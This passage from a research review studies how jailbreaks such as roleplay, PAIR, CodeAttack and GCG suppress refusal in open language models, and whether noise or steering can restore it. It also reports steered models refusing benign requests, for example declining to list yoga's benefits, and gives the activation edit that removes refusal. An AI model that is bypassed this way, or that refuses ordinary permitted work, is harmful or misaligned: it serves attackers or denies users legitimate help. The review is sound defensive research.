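| AdvBench, where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, at the request | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 |
| HarmBench, where the answer begins | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The harm signal at the request was about equally strong whether or not the roleplay worked, though in Gemma and Qwen2.5 it was slightly stronger when the roleplay worked. How clearly a model recognises harm at the request therefore doesn't explain why only some requests get through. The signal at the start of the answer does differ between successful and failed roleplays.

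A low score can mean that the average difference in activations between harmful and benign requests has shrunk or that it now points in another direction. Both happened on AdvBench, where the difference at the start of the answer kept only 17% to 29% of its original length in these three models and changed direction considerably. But shrinkage was more closely linked to lost refusals. In all 20 comparisons, the difference had shrunk more where the roleplay succeeded, while its direction had changed more in only 13. This fits the resonance account, in which the same signal is still present but weaker. However, the length of an average difference does not show how much information remains, because even a small difference is easy to detect if activations vary little from one request to the next.

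The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and with roleplay prompts that other language models had generated. Qwen3-14B still gave harmful help in about 90% of cases even when it could reason before answering.

Chowdhury and colleagues caution that the prompts for Llama and Qwen differed in more than the roleplay text. The plain prompts began with the standard message "You are a helpful assistant", and the roleplay prompts did not. Gemma does not accept such messages but still scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 where the answer begins, so the pattern can occur without this difference. They also caution that some comparisons had very few surviving refusals. Llama still refused only 4 of 457 AdvBench requests in the academic roleplay, and Qwen3 refused none in any of the four roleplays. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers excluded roleplays with fewer than 20 surviving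 refusals.

The models' architecture guarantees part of the result at the request. The models process text in order, so instructions after the request cannot change the activations at the request, just as forced words at the start of a reply cannot change the activations in the prompt. The roleplays also put a persona and a scenario before the request, which could have weakened the harm signal there, but the high scores show that they mostly did not.

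### Attempts to repair refusal in roleplay

To test whether the weakened signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part back. They added α(r − δ), where α sets the strength, to the activations in one layer at the tokens that introduce the answer. In Llama, this restored refusal for every request that the roleplays had got past the model. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings restored between 71% and 100% of refusals, depending on the roleplay. Results for Qwen3 were erratic, with refusal rising by 100 percentage points in the historical roleplay on AdvBench and by 0.2 points in the military one. They also suppressed the harm difference in plain requests, and in the most extreme case the model stopped refusing 97% of them.

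The 100% figures are best read as upper limits, because the researchers tested each repair on the same requests they used to build it and reported the best combination of layer and strength. A strength of 1 would have restored the original average difference, but the best results in these three models needed strengths of 1.5 to 3, well beyond repairing the damage. The experiment edited only harmful requests, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

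A separate experiment did include benign requests. The researchers divided each roleplay into a persona, a scenario and a suffix with instructions about the task and format. Using one set of requests, they measured the average change in activations when the scenario was added to the suffix. They then reversed this change on other requests. The edit raised refusal rates by the following amounts, averaged over two roleplays and two layers:

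| Model | Rise in refusal of harmful requests | Rise in refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 points | 33.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.6 points | 87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.9 points | 0.3 points |

In Gemma, refusals of benign requests rose more than refusals of harmful ones, so the edit mainly made the model refuse more in general. The figures for benign requests are hard to interpret, however, because the roleplay had already spoiled many of the answers. The language model that judged the replies classed about 40% of Llama's answers to benign requests as harmful even without the edit. Some of these answers may have been misjudged, but others may have contained harmful material because of the roleplay, in which case refusing was not necessarily a mistake.

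Another edit was far more selective. In Llama's security-exercise roleplay, the researchers chose three attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. They replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs that the same heads produced for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while benign refusals rose by only 0.4 points. (Most of the test requests had appeared in earlier stages of the research, so this was not a fully fresh test.)

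The difference probably arises because the earlier edit added the same vector to every request, whereas the replaced outputs came from each request's own run and could differ between harmful and benign requests. Random noise carries no information about the request, so it can restore refusal of harmful requests without also causing refusal of benign ones only if the jailbroken model still processes the two differently.

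These experiments show that activations where the answer begins can control refusal, but not that the harm signal at the request normally produces those activations. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link a "safety relay" and say they have not identified how it works. Editing the activations could trigger refusal in some other way. The claim that models refuse because they recognise harm at the request therefore remains plausible but unproven for roleplay jailbreaks.

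The study also has some bearing on the fragility account. Averaged over three models, the complete roleplays produced harmful compliance in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for plain requests. Compliance was still 66% without the persona and about 51% when either the scenario or the suffix was removed. Since a roleplay still works about half the time after losing a whole section, noise that garbles a few words seems unlikely to break it.

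### Jailbreaks that weaken recognition itself

Other attacks seem to weaken the harm signal before the model begins to answer. Besides DAN and CodeAttack, *HARC* examines PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies. Successful PAIR prompts turned the harmfulness reading negative but left the refusal reading active. This is a problem for premise 1, because the prompt no longer registers as harmful. It is also awkward for premise 2, because the model complied despite the refusal signal.

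*HARC* also describes a training method that strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals together on harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut PAIR's attack success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rates fell from 75% to 14% for PAIR and from 42% to 34% for CodeAttack. According to the paper, the training can only amplify an existing signal, and CodeAttack prompts had almost none along either direction. Noise has the same limitation. The improvement on PAIR shows that a defence can still work when the harmfulness reading is negative, but training changes the model itself, which noise does not.

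A reading near zero could also mean that the researchers measured along the wrong direction. *HARC* derives its harmfulness direction from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, and a request that CodeAttack disguises as a programming task resembles neither. *HARC* suggests including such attacks when calculating the direction. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories. The model may therefore still have some recognition of harmful intent under CodeAttack that this measurement missed.

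Evidence on optimised suffixes is more encouraging for premise 1. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* identifies a pattern in earlier activations that normally leads to refusal. It often survives GCG, an attack that optimises a nonsense suffix, even though the attack suppresses the final refusal signal. The paper treats requests written in code or cipher as a boundary case for its detector.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the broadest evidence against premise 1, covering seven chat models, 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The paper calculates a harmfulness direction and measures how closely activations at the end of the instruction align with it. Effective jailbreaks reduced this alignment in most models, though much less in MPT-7B. But the size of the reduction did not predict success. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest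 reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B, whereas a roleplay prompt called AIM succeeded 97% of the time.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the reduction helps cause compliance. They calculated the average change that one kind of jailbreak makes to the activations, then subtracted this change while the model responded to requests that used other, previously successful jailbreaks. On Vicuna-13B, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 2%. When they removed the harmfulness component from this change before subtracting it, the rate fell only to 48%. Removing the component also noticeably weakened the defence in five of the other six models, but made little difference in MPT-7B. Lowering the harm reading therefore seems to be an important part of how these jailbreaks work, but not the only part.

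Much of this can be reconciled with the roleplay results. One reason is that the harmfulness direction in Ball and colleagues' study may partly represent refusal. They checked it by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that adding the refusal direction has the same effect. They also worked mainly with middle layers. *HARC* finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and separate only later. When Ball and colleagues calculated the harmfulness direction from all the instruction's tokens, the reductions became smaller in every model except MPT-7B.

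Cosine similarity, the measure Ball and colleagues used, can also make a signal look weaker than it is. It divides the part of an activation that lies along a direction, here the harmfulness direction, by the activation's total length. If that part is 3 and the total length is 5, the similarity is 0.6. If a jailbreak adds unrelated content that doubles the total length to 10, the similarity falls to 0.3, although the part along the direction is still 3.

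More importantly, the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared a jailbroken request with the same request in plain form, while Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful and benign requests inside the same roleplay. Suppose a plain harmful request has a harm reading of 10, a plain benign one has a reading of 2, and a jailbreak lowers both by 6. The readings become 4 and −4, so the gap between them is still 8, even though the harmful request's drop from 10 to 4 looks like a large loss of recognition when viewed alone.

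Recognition, in the sense of distinguishing harmful requests from matched benign ones, would then be intact. This would be a favourable case for the resonance account, because the harmful request would have dropped below the refusal threshold while staying above the benign one. The shift would also explain why subtracting a fixed vector works so well, since the subtraction would undo it. Testing this explanation would require making both comparisons on the same prompts. A shift cannot fully explain roleplay, where the gap between harmful and benign requests had shrunk by the time the answer began.

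Ball and colleagues' control experiment is the closest of these tests to adding noise. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length as the jailbreak vectors, between 57% and 85% of the previously successful attacks still worked, depending on the model. Some of the others failed because the reply no longer addressed the question, rather than because the model refused. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals. This fits the threshold model's prediction that a push in a chosen direction works better than a push in a random direction.

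### Where noise should fail

The evidence that a jailbroken model still recognises harmful intent (premise 1) is good for roleplay and forced reply openings, partial for persuasion and optimised suffixes, and weak for requests rewritten by PAIR or disguised as code. If the resonance account is right, noise should do more to restore refusal for the attacks where this evidence is stronger.

| Attack | Does harm recognition survive? | What the resonance account predicts |
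|---|---|---|
| Forced reply opening | Yes, at full strength in the prompt | Noise in the prompt should not help, because the signal there is not weak |
| Roleplay | Yes at the request, but weakly where the answer begins | Noise should help more where the answer begins than at the request |
| Persuasion | In most prompts, on the evidence from Qwen2 | Noise should help mainly with prompts that still have a clear harm reading |
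| Optimised suffix | Probably, since an early refusal pattern often survives | Noise may help if it acts before the final refusal signal disappears |
| Rewriting with PAIR | Apparently not in the prompt | Noise in the prompt should fail |
| CodeAttack | Apparently not in the prompt | Noise in the prompt should fail |

If a jailbreak pushes the harm signal below that of a benign request, adding noise should cause more refusals of the benign request than of the jailbroken one. Suppose the signal is −0.2 in the earlier worked example, where the threshold is 1 and a benign request has a signal of 0. At a noise level of 0.68, the detector would refuse the jailbroken request about 4% of the time and the benign one about 7% of the time. More noise would raise both rates, but the detector would always be more likely to refuse the benign request.

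PAIR is therefore a particularly useful test. An attacker finds each PAIR prompt by rewriting it repeatedly, so if the fragility account is right, small disturbances should often break the prompt. If the resonance account is right, they should not restore refusal selectively, because the prompt has little harm signal left to lift. Noise working well against PAIR and poorly against roleplay would favour the fragility account.

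Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal judgement of harmfulness. Such a model complies without any jailbreak text, so if noise made it refuse plain harmful requests more often than matched benign ones, damage to a jailbreak could not be the explanation. A failure would be less informative, because the training might have cut the link between recognition and refusal or lowered the signal too far for noise to raise it above the refusal threshold.

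## Whether refusal has a threshold, and how far below it a jailbreak leaves the signal

For the resonance account to hold, the model must still recognise harm after the jailbreak, refusal must switch on at some level of the signal (premise 2), and the jailbreak must leave the signal only slightly below that level (premise 3). Researchers can investigate premises 2 and 3 by pushing a model's activations towards refusal in measured steps and recording when it begins to refuse.

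### How researchers find and change the refusal direction

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Like the harmfulness direction, the refusal direction *r* is a difference between average activations, in this case on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The researchers calculated a candidate at every layer for each of the fixed tokens that follow an instruction. They tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much.

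To cause refusal, they added *r* to the activations in the layer where they had found it. To prevent refusal, they removed whatever part of each activation lay along the direction. If *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, this edit replaces an activation *x* with

x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The second edit applied to every layer and every token. Both edits worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. After the first edit, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

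Later work found more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing any one of the 11 directions reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, whereas removing a direction calculated from a mixture of refusals reversed up to 81%.

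Yet adding enough of almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, and the choice of direction mainly changed the reason they gave. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for two directions, one for refusals due to missing knowledge and one for safety refusals. Adding either generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama models. These results are compatible with premise 2, because several directions can contribute to a single quantity that has a threshold.

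*Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that refusal is spread over many dimensions in an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model, because the steering vector has sizeable values in many coordinates. This is weak evidence against a single refusal direction, because any one direction in a space with thousands of coordinates will usually have nonzero values in most of them, just as a line running north-east has both a northern and an eastern part.

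### Whether refusal switches on suddenly

If refusal has a sharp threshold, the model should comply with a prompt until the push toward refusal reaches some strength, and refuse beyond it. But most experiments report averages over many prompts, and a smoothly rising average does not rule out a threshold, because each prompt may switch at a different strength. For example, if 100 prompts have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 10, the overall refusal rate will rise by ten percentage points for each unit of push, even though each prompt switches abruptly.

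Joad and colleagues report some of the more detailed measurements. The table shows the refusal rates they found in Gemma-2-9B for a general safety direction and for the direction associated with incomplete questions.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts, safety direction | Benign prompts, safety direction | Benign prompts, incomplete-question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 20% |
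| 30 | 97% | 59% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Refusals of benign prompts rise steeply along the safety direction and more gradually along the other. The start of the curves is less certain. Joad and colleagues put every refusal rate without steering at 50%, because they had chosen the test prompts to give that result. The true starting rate was probably lower, since a 50% start would mean that a weak push towards refusal halved the refusals of benign prompts. They do list results without steering for Llama-3-8B, which refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of benign ones.

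Llama refused more harmful prompts as the strength of the safety direction increased, slowly at first and then steeply. The refusal rate rose from 44% to 58% at a strength of 1 and reached 99% at 2.5. The exact values are doubtful because the accuracy figures listed alongside the lower strengths don't match the refusal rates. We would expect an S-shaped curve like this if prompts had thresholds at different distances, but also if Llama's response to each prompt changed gradually.

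With a fixed push of strength 10, the gap between Gemma's refusal rates on harmful and benign requests was 70 percentage points. It fell to 38 points at a strength of 30 and 1 point at 60. Joad and colleagues report that the gap is largest at intermediate strengths. A fixed push, with no randomness, can therefore produce the rise and fall in selectivity associated with stochastic resonance. An experimenter who finds such a curve for noise should check whether a fixed push also produces it.

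Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotated activations instead of adding a vector to them. They turned the part of each activation that lay in a plane containing the refusal direction, testing every 10 degrees of a full circle. Each of their six models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, tended to refuse harmful requests across a broad arc of angles and to comply across an opposite arc, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Both tendencies were strongest near the middle of their arcs and faded towards the edges.

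The replies between the two arcs were often neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B to create a hoax website, it refused at 20 degrees and complied at 200. At 100 degrees it said it would not create a real site but described a fictional one, and at 300 it condemned the idea and offered to help with a responsible website instead. The threshold model leaves out these intermediate replies.

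Refusal can also change direction as steering gets stronger. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested 50 refusal-suppressing concepts per model at 18 strengths on 200 harmful requests. For some concepts, refusal fell at first, then levelled off or rose again at higher strengths. These rebounds were more common in Llama and Ministral than in Qwen. The paper suggests that strong steering may push activations outside the range the model normally encounters.

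The scoring method can also distort the refusal rates measured at high steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared an independent judge with a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot". The two agreed on 78% of replies overall, but on only 60% at a steering strength of 10 and 50% at 20, where many replies had degenerated into repetition. The program counts such replies as non-refusals, so a falling refusal rate under strong steering may reflect gibberish rather than compliance.

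None of these curves is a clean step, so the evidence supports only a limited version of premise 2, in which refusal often changes quickly over a moderate range of push strengths but becomes irregular outside it. A sharper test would take one prompt, apply each strength many times with different random seeds, and measure how quickly that prompt's refusal rate rises with strength.

### How the choice of the next token creates a threshold

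A model's internal processing could be perfectly smooth and refusal would still have a threshold, because the software has to choose one token at a time. Suppose the reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and let *m* be the score the model gives "Sorry" minus the score it gives "Sure". Sampling picks "Sorry" with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, always picks the token with the higher score.

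| Score difference *m* | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| −0.1 | 0% | 45% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 55% | 52% |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 88% |

With greedy decoding, a change of 0.2 in the score difference is enough to turn certain compliance into certain refusal. At a temperature of 1, the same change raises the chance of refusal by only about five percentage points. Many steering experiments use greedy decoding, including those in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. If the response to a prompt in these experiments switches abruptly between compliance and refusal, the cause may be the decoding rule rather than a threshold inside the model.

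Sampling is itself a form of noise. It is mathematically equivalent to adding a separate random number, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, to each token's score and then picking the token with the highest total. With two tokens, this adds noise to *m* with a standard deviation of about 1.8 at a temperature of 1, or 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5.

Noise in the activations acts before sampling, so it changes the token scores themselves and may also change how the model interprets the rest of the prompt. Sampling doesn't affect how the model processes the prompt, but it adds a random choice at every token of the reply. The advantage of sampling for a defender is that it acts directly on the choice between refusing and complying, whereas activation noise also disturbs thousands of other quantities.

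This gives a simple check on premise 3. If a jailbreak left the model just short of refusing, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 would already produce a refusal almost half the time. In the two-token example, a jailbreak that succeeds in 95% of repeated runs on the same prompt must have lowered *m* to about −2.9. The model is then well below the threshold, even relative to the considerable noise that sampling adds.

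Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much sampling changes a model's reply to the same request. He gave 876 plain harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced replies with different labels across the 20 runs.

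Even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across the five runs, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and to inconsistent judging. If rounding is responsible, a few prompts must lie extremely close to the point where the model switches between refusing and complying.

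Most prompts never changed label, so they were probably far from the threshold. Unstable prompts were more common among requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed for 89% of copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen used no jailbreaks, so his results don't show where jailbroken prompts lie relative to the threshold. Repeating the experiment with jailbroken prompts would be an easy way to find out, because it requires no access to activations.

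### What written reasoning changes

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more than one opportunity to decide whether to refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning:

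| Steering away from refusal | Written reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning made refusal harder to remove, since deleting it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. Reasoning that the model wrote under steering had the opposite effect. It led to compliance in about half the cases even after the steering stopped, so some of the steering's effect persists through the text.

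For a jailbroken model, the same mechanism could help a defender. Noise that makes the reasoning more cautious early on might have a large effect on the answer, because every later token builds on that text. But reasoning that already leans towards compliance might cancel a small push towards caution. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and only removed refusal, so it is not clear that restoring it would be as easy. Their results do suggest that a measurement at the end of the prompt will not capture the whole distance to refusal in a reasoning model.

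### How large a push restores refusal

The smallest push that makes a model refuse a jailbroken prompt is a natural measure of how far that prompt is below the refusal threshold. The measure depends on the direction of the push, the layer and the number of tokens that receive it, so it is most useful for comparing prompts when all three are held fixed. If jailbroken prompts needed much smaller pushes than benign ones, premise 3 would look plausible, and noise might make the model refuse jailbroken prompts while still answering benign ones.

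Researchers have mostly looked for the strength that works best rather than the smallest that works, so their results give only upper limits on the smallest. In the roleplay repairs described earlier, the best strengths in three models were 1.5 to 3 times the missing harm difference. This suggests a substantial gap, though a weaker push might have restored many refusals too.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compared steering every prompt equally with steering that depends on the prompt. Their method learns a matrix Δ that turns an activation *h* into a steering vector:

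h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength. The researchers choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector *r* for malicious ones. They first find the directions in which the activations of benign prompts stay close to zero, and make Δ respond only to those directions. They then fit Δ to malicious prompts by regression. As a result, a benign prompt passes through nearly unchanged however large λ is, while a malicious one moves towards refusal.

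The tests covered seven attacks, each based on 100 harmful questions: AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, PAIR and ReNeLLM. They include roleplay, optimised text, encoded requests and automatic rewriting. The safe questions in the table come from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model and measure | No defence | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
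| Llama-3.1-8B: attacks stopped | 48% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: safe questions answered | 92% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: attacks stopped | 21% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: safe questions answered | 97% | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B: attacks stopped | 25% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B: safe questions answered | 82% | 6% | 79% |

A strong enough push along the refusal direction stops practically every attack, so none of these jailbreaks makes refusal impossible. But at the strength in the table, Llama and Gemma also refuse nearly all the safe questions. The plain vector also cut Qwen's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 96% to 1%, while AlphaSteer left it at 95%. Premise 3 requires jailbroken prompts to be close to the threshold, and a push this strong cannot show that they are.

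AlphaSteer's selectivity means that its matrix can detect a difference between jailbroken and ordinary prompts. That difference may be the model's recognition of harm, but it could also be the unusual wording and format of jailbreaks. Sheng and colleagues tested benign instructions, safe questions and mathematics problems, but not benign requests inside the same jailbreak templates, which would have separated the two explanations. The PAIR results add to the doubt, because AlphaSteer stopped 88% to 98% of PAIR attacks even though *HARC* found that successful PAIR prompts had a negative harmfulness reading.

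A defence from November 2026 avoids choosing a refusal direction at all. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, monitor how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens while it writes. They compare this spread with its level in the same prompt and build up a control signal *C* when the spread stays unusually wide. They then multiply one layer's update to the most recent tokens by

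ω = 1 − βC

where β sets the sensitivity and ω cannot fall below −1. A value of 1 leaves the update alone, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it.

Dang and colleagues used six of the seven AlphaSteer attacks, replacing PAIR with a multilingual attack. On average, TERM raised the share of attacks stopped from 38% to 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 98% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 89% in Gemma-2-9B. The share of benign questions refused fell from 5.6% to 1.4% in Llama, from 5.0% to 0.6% in Qwen and from 13.7% to 6.8% in Gemma. The benefit varied widely among other models. The share of attacks stopped rose from 45% to 87% in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 67% to 68% in Qwen3-8B.

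When the researchers allowed TERM to weaken the layer's update but not reverse it, TERM stopped only 42% of attacks on Llama, barely more than the 38% that failed without any defence. Weakening the update was therefore not enough, and TERM had to reverse it. This is modest evidence against the idea that any disruption of a jailbreak's processing will restore refusal, although it concerns only one layer.

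In Llama, the reversed updates also consistently moved activations for GCG attacks towards the refusal direction and those for XSTest questions away from it. Random noise would push each group both ways equally often. Dang and colleagues also found that selectivity depended on timing. Without the comparison with the prompt's own level of attention spread, TERM still stopped 94% of attacks but refused 78% of the benign questions.

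Both defences show that refusal is recoverable, but this is weaker than premise 3 because it doesn't establish that jailbreaks leave the refusal signal just below its threshold. AlphaSteer and the plain vector push strongly, and TERM can reverse a layer's entire update, so these methods might restore refusal even if the signal were far below the threshold.

### Why random noise makes an inefficient push

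Premise 4 requires noise to reach the refusal signal before it disrupts everything else. This is difficult because the noise spreads across all the dimensions of an activation, and little of it lies along the refusal direction. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, that direction receives on average only 1/4,096 of the noise's squared length. Noise that typically moves the activation by σ along the refusal direction therefore has a total length of about 64σ. For *d* numbers the length is about σ√d, because its square is a sum of *d* terms that average σ² each.

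For example, suppose an activation has a length of 100 and needs a push of 5 to reach the refusal threshold. Steering can add exactly that push, which is 5% of the activation's length. Noise with σ = 5 reaches the threshold in only 16% of runs, and its total length is about 320, more than three times the activation's. Even if the gap were only 1, noise that closed it equally often would have a length of 64. It is hard to see how a model could still write a sensible reply with this much noise, unless most of the other directions have little effect on its output.

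Adding independent noise at several tokens weakens the effect further, because the random pushes partly cancel when later layers combine information from different tokens. Steering usually avoids this by pushing every token the same way. If a layer averages 16 tokens equally, the typical movement along the refusal direction shrinks to a quarter of its size at a single token.

Having several refusal directions makes noise somewhat more likely to restore refusal. If a push of 2σ along one direction triggers refusal, noise will push that far about 2% of the time. With 11 unrelated directions, each able to trigger refusal at that distance, the chance would be about 22%. But many of the directions that Joad and colleagues found are similar to one another, so the real advantage would be smaller. The additional directions would also make the model more likely to refuse benign requests.

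Evidence from steering for other purposes supports the idea that the part of an added vector along the refusal direction matters most. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness to six models, then attacked the models with simple jailbreaks. Some vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction reliably predicted its effect, unlike the meaning of the trait.

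When the attack told the model to begin its reply with a set sentence, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, and the effects on attack success became smaller, so the overlap causes some of the effect.

Their figures give a rough estimate of a random push's effect. In Llama-2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with the refusal direction. According to the fitted line for that model, an overlap of this size is equally likely to raise or lower the attack success rate, by only about 0.6 percentage points per unit of steering strength. A strong random push could also affect the rate by disrupting the model, which this estimate does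 not include.

Direct tests of random directions are not encouraging either. When Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a random plane, refusal hardly changed in five of their six models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) broke activations into many features, each with its own direction. Adding the direction of a randomly chosen feature to Qwen3-4B reduced its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 69% to 2%, whereas adding a refusal-related feature raised them to 95%. Unlike rotation, addition changes an activation's length, which may explain why only the random addition reduced refusal so much. Both experiments used plain requests and fixed random directions, so they don't rule out a benefit from fresh noise on jailbroken prompts.

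The best reply to the geometric objection is that later layers may reshape noise added early on. If the noise is small, the refusal signal changes by approximately *g · ε*, where ε is the noise and *g* describes how sensitive the later signal is to each number in the early activation. This change has a standard deviation of σ|g|, where |g| is the length of *g*. If the layers in between greatly amplify the relevant part of the noise, a small σ could be enough. Lin and colleagues found that changing a single number can restore refusal, which suggests that models are sometimes this sensitive.

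Amplification does not remove the disadvantage of spreading noise over every dimension. A fixed push along *g* would produce the same typical change in the refusal signal with 1/64 of the total length, consistent with the earlier theorem favouring a constant shift. The reply also holds only if the layers amplify the part that affects refusal more than the parts that affect grammar, meaning and the rest of the answer. If they amplify everything equally, adding noise earlier will bring both refusal and gibberish sooner.

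## Noise in the input embeddings that brings refusal back

If later layers amplify small changes made early in the model, noise in the input embeddings might restore refusal at levels too low to turn the reply into gibberish. The May 2026 study by Lin and colleagues comes closest to testing this. But it aimed to detect jailbreaks, so it mostly measured whether a search could find a disturbance that restores refusal, not how often a random one does.

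### What the researchers disturbed

The experiments used three open chat models, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which contains 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching topics. Besides GCG and PAIR, the researchers used three other attacks:

- RS (random search) adds a suffix and keeps changing a few neighbouring tokens at random until the model complies.
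- I-FSJ fills the prompt with worked examples and special system tokens.
- AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the five against this defence, adapts several jailbreak strategies to the target model.

The researchers kept the prompts that had succeeded, then varied four features of the disturbance:

| Feature | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the model | The prompt's characters, the embeddings, or activations in later layers | Embeddings worked best |
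| Tokens | The last word, the three most harmful words, words that set up a fictional story, or random tokens | The last word worked best |
| Numbers changed per token | 1, 5, 10 or 20 | No clear difference |
| Strength | −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05 | Refusals at scattered values, and often gibberish beyond about 20 |

The paper writes the strength as ‖δ‖², the squared length of the disturbance δ. A squared length cannot be negative, so this number must in effect be a signed displacement, an amount *c* added to one of the embedding's numbers, with the sign giving the direction. It is unclear from the notation whether *c* reaches 30 or only its square does. If only the square does, the largest displacement would be about 5.5.

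A full scan tests 1,201 noise strengths. The researchers sorted the replies into refusals, gibberish, and replies that the noise had changed little or not at all. They report that scanning always found some noise that made a jailbroken prompt produce a refusal, but never found any that did so for a benign prompt.

### Why the scan does not look like a simple threshold

Very strong disturbances produced gibberish for both jailbroken and benign prompts. The resonance and fragility accounts both require an upper limit of this kind, so this result doesn't favor either one.

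At lower strengths, denials and unaffected replies alternated. Lin and colleagues had expected a symmetrical pattern, with unaffected replies near zero, denials at moderate strengths in both directions and gibberish beyond them. In the simplest threshold model, adding *c* changes the refusal signal by *gc*, and the language model refuses whenever *s + gc* exceeds *θ*. Denials should then fill one unbroken range on only one side of zero, ending where gibberish begins.

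The alternating pattern rules out this straight-line version, at least for displacements this large. The signal could still cross a threshold many times if it rose and fell irregularly as *c* changed. But the noise would then be altering the signal in complicated ways, which is quite different from simply lifting a weak signal over the threshold. Part of the alternation might also come from instability in the model's replies, since Larsen saw some prompts switch between refusal and compliance with no added noise. Repeating the test several times at each noise strength would show how much of the alternation comes from this instability.

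The scan also illustrates why a peak in refusal would be weak evidence for resonance. Suppose a model refuses at 30% of the displacements between 2 and 20 in either direction, and at no others. Normally distributed noise would then restore refusal about 1% of the time with σ = 1, about 24% with σ = 10 and about 8% with σ = 50. Refusal rises and then falls, as resonance predicts, even though the calculation assumes nothing about a harm signal.

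No single number in the embedding seemed to matter more than any other, which is also hard to reconcile with the threshold model. If refusal depended on one signal, that signal should be more sensitive to some numbers than to others, and much smaller displacements of those numbers should bring refusal back.

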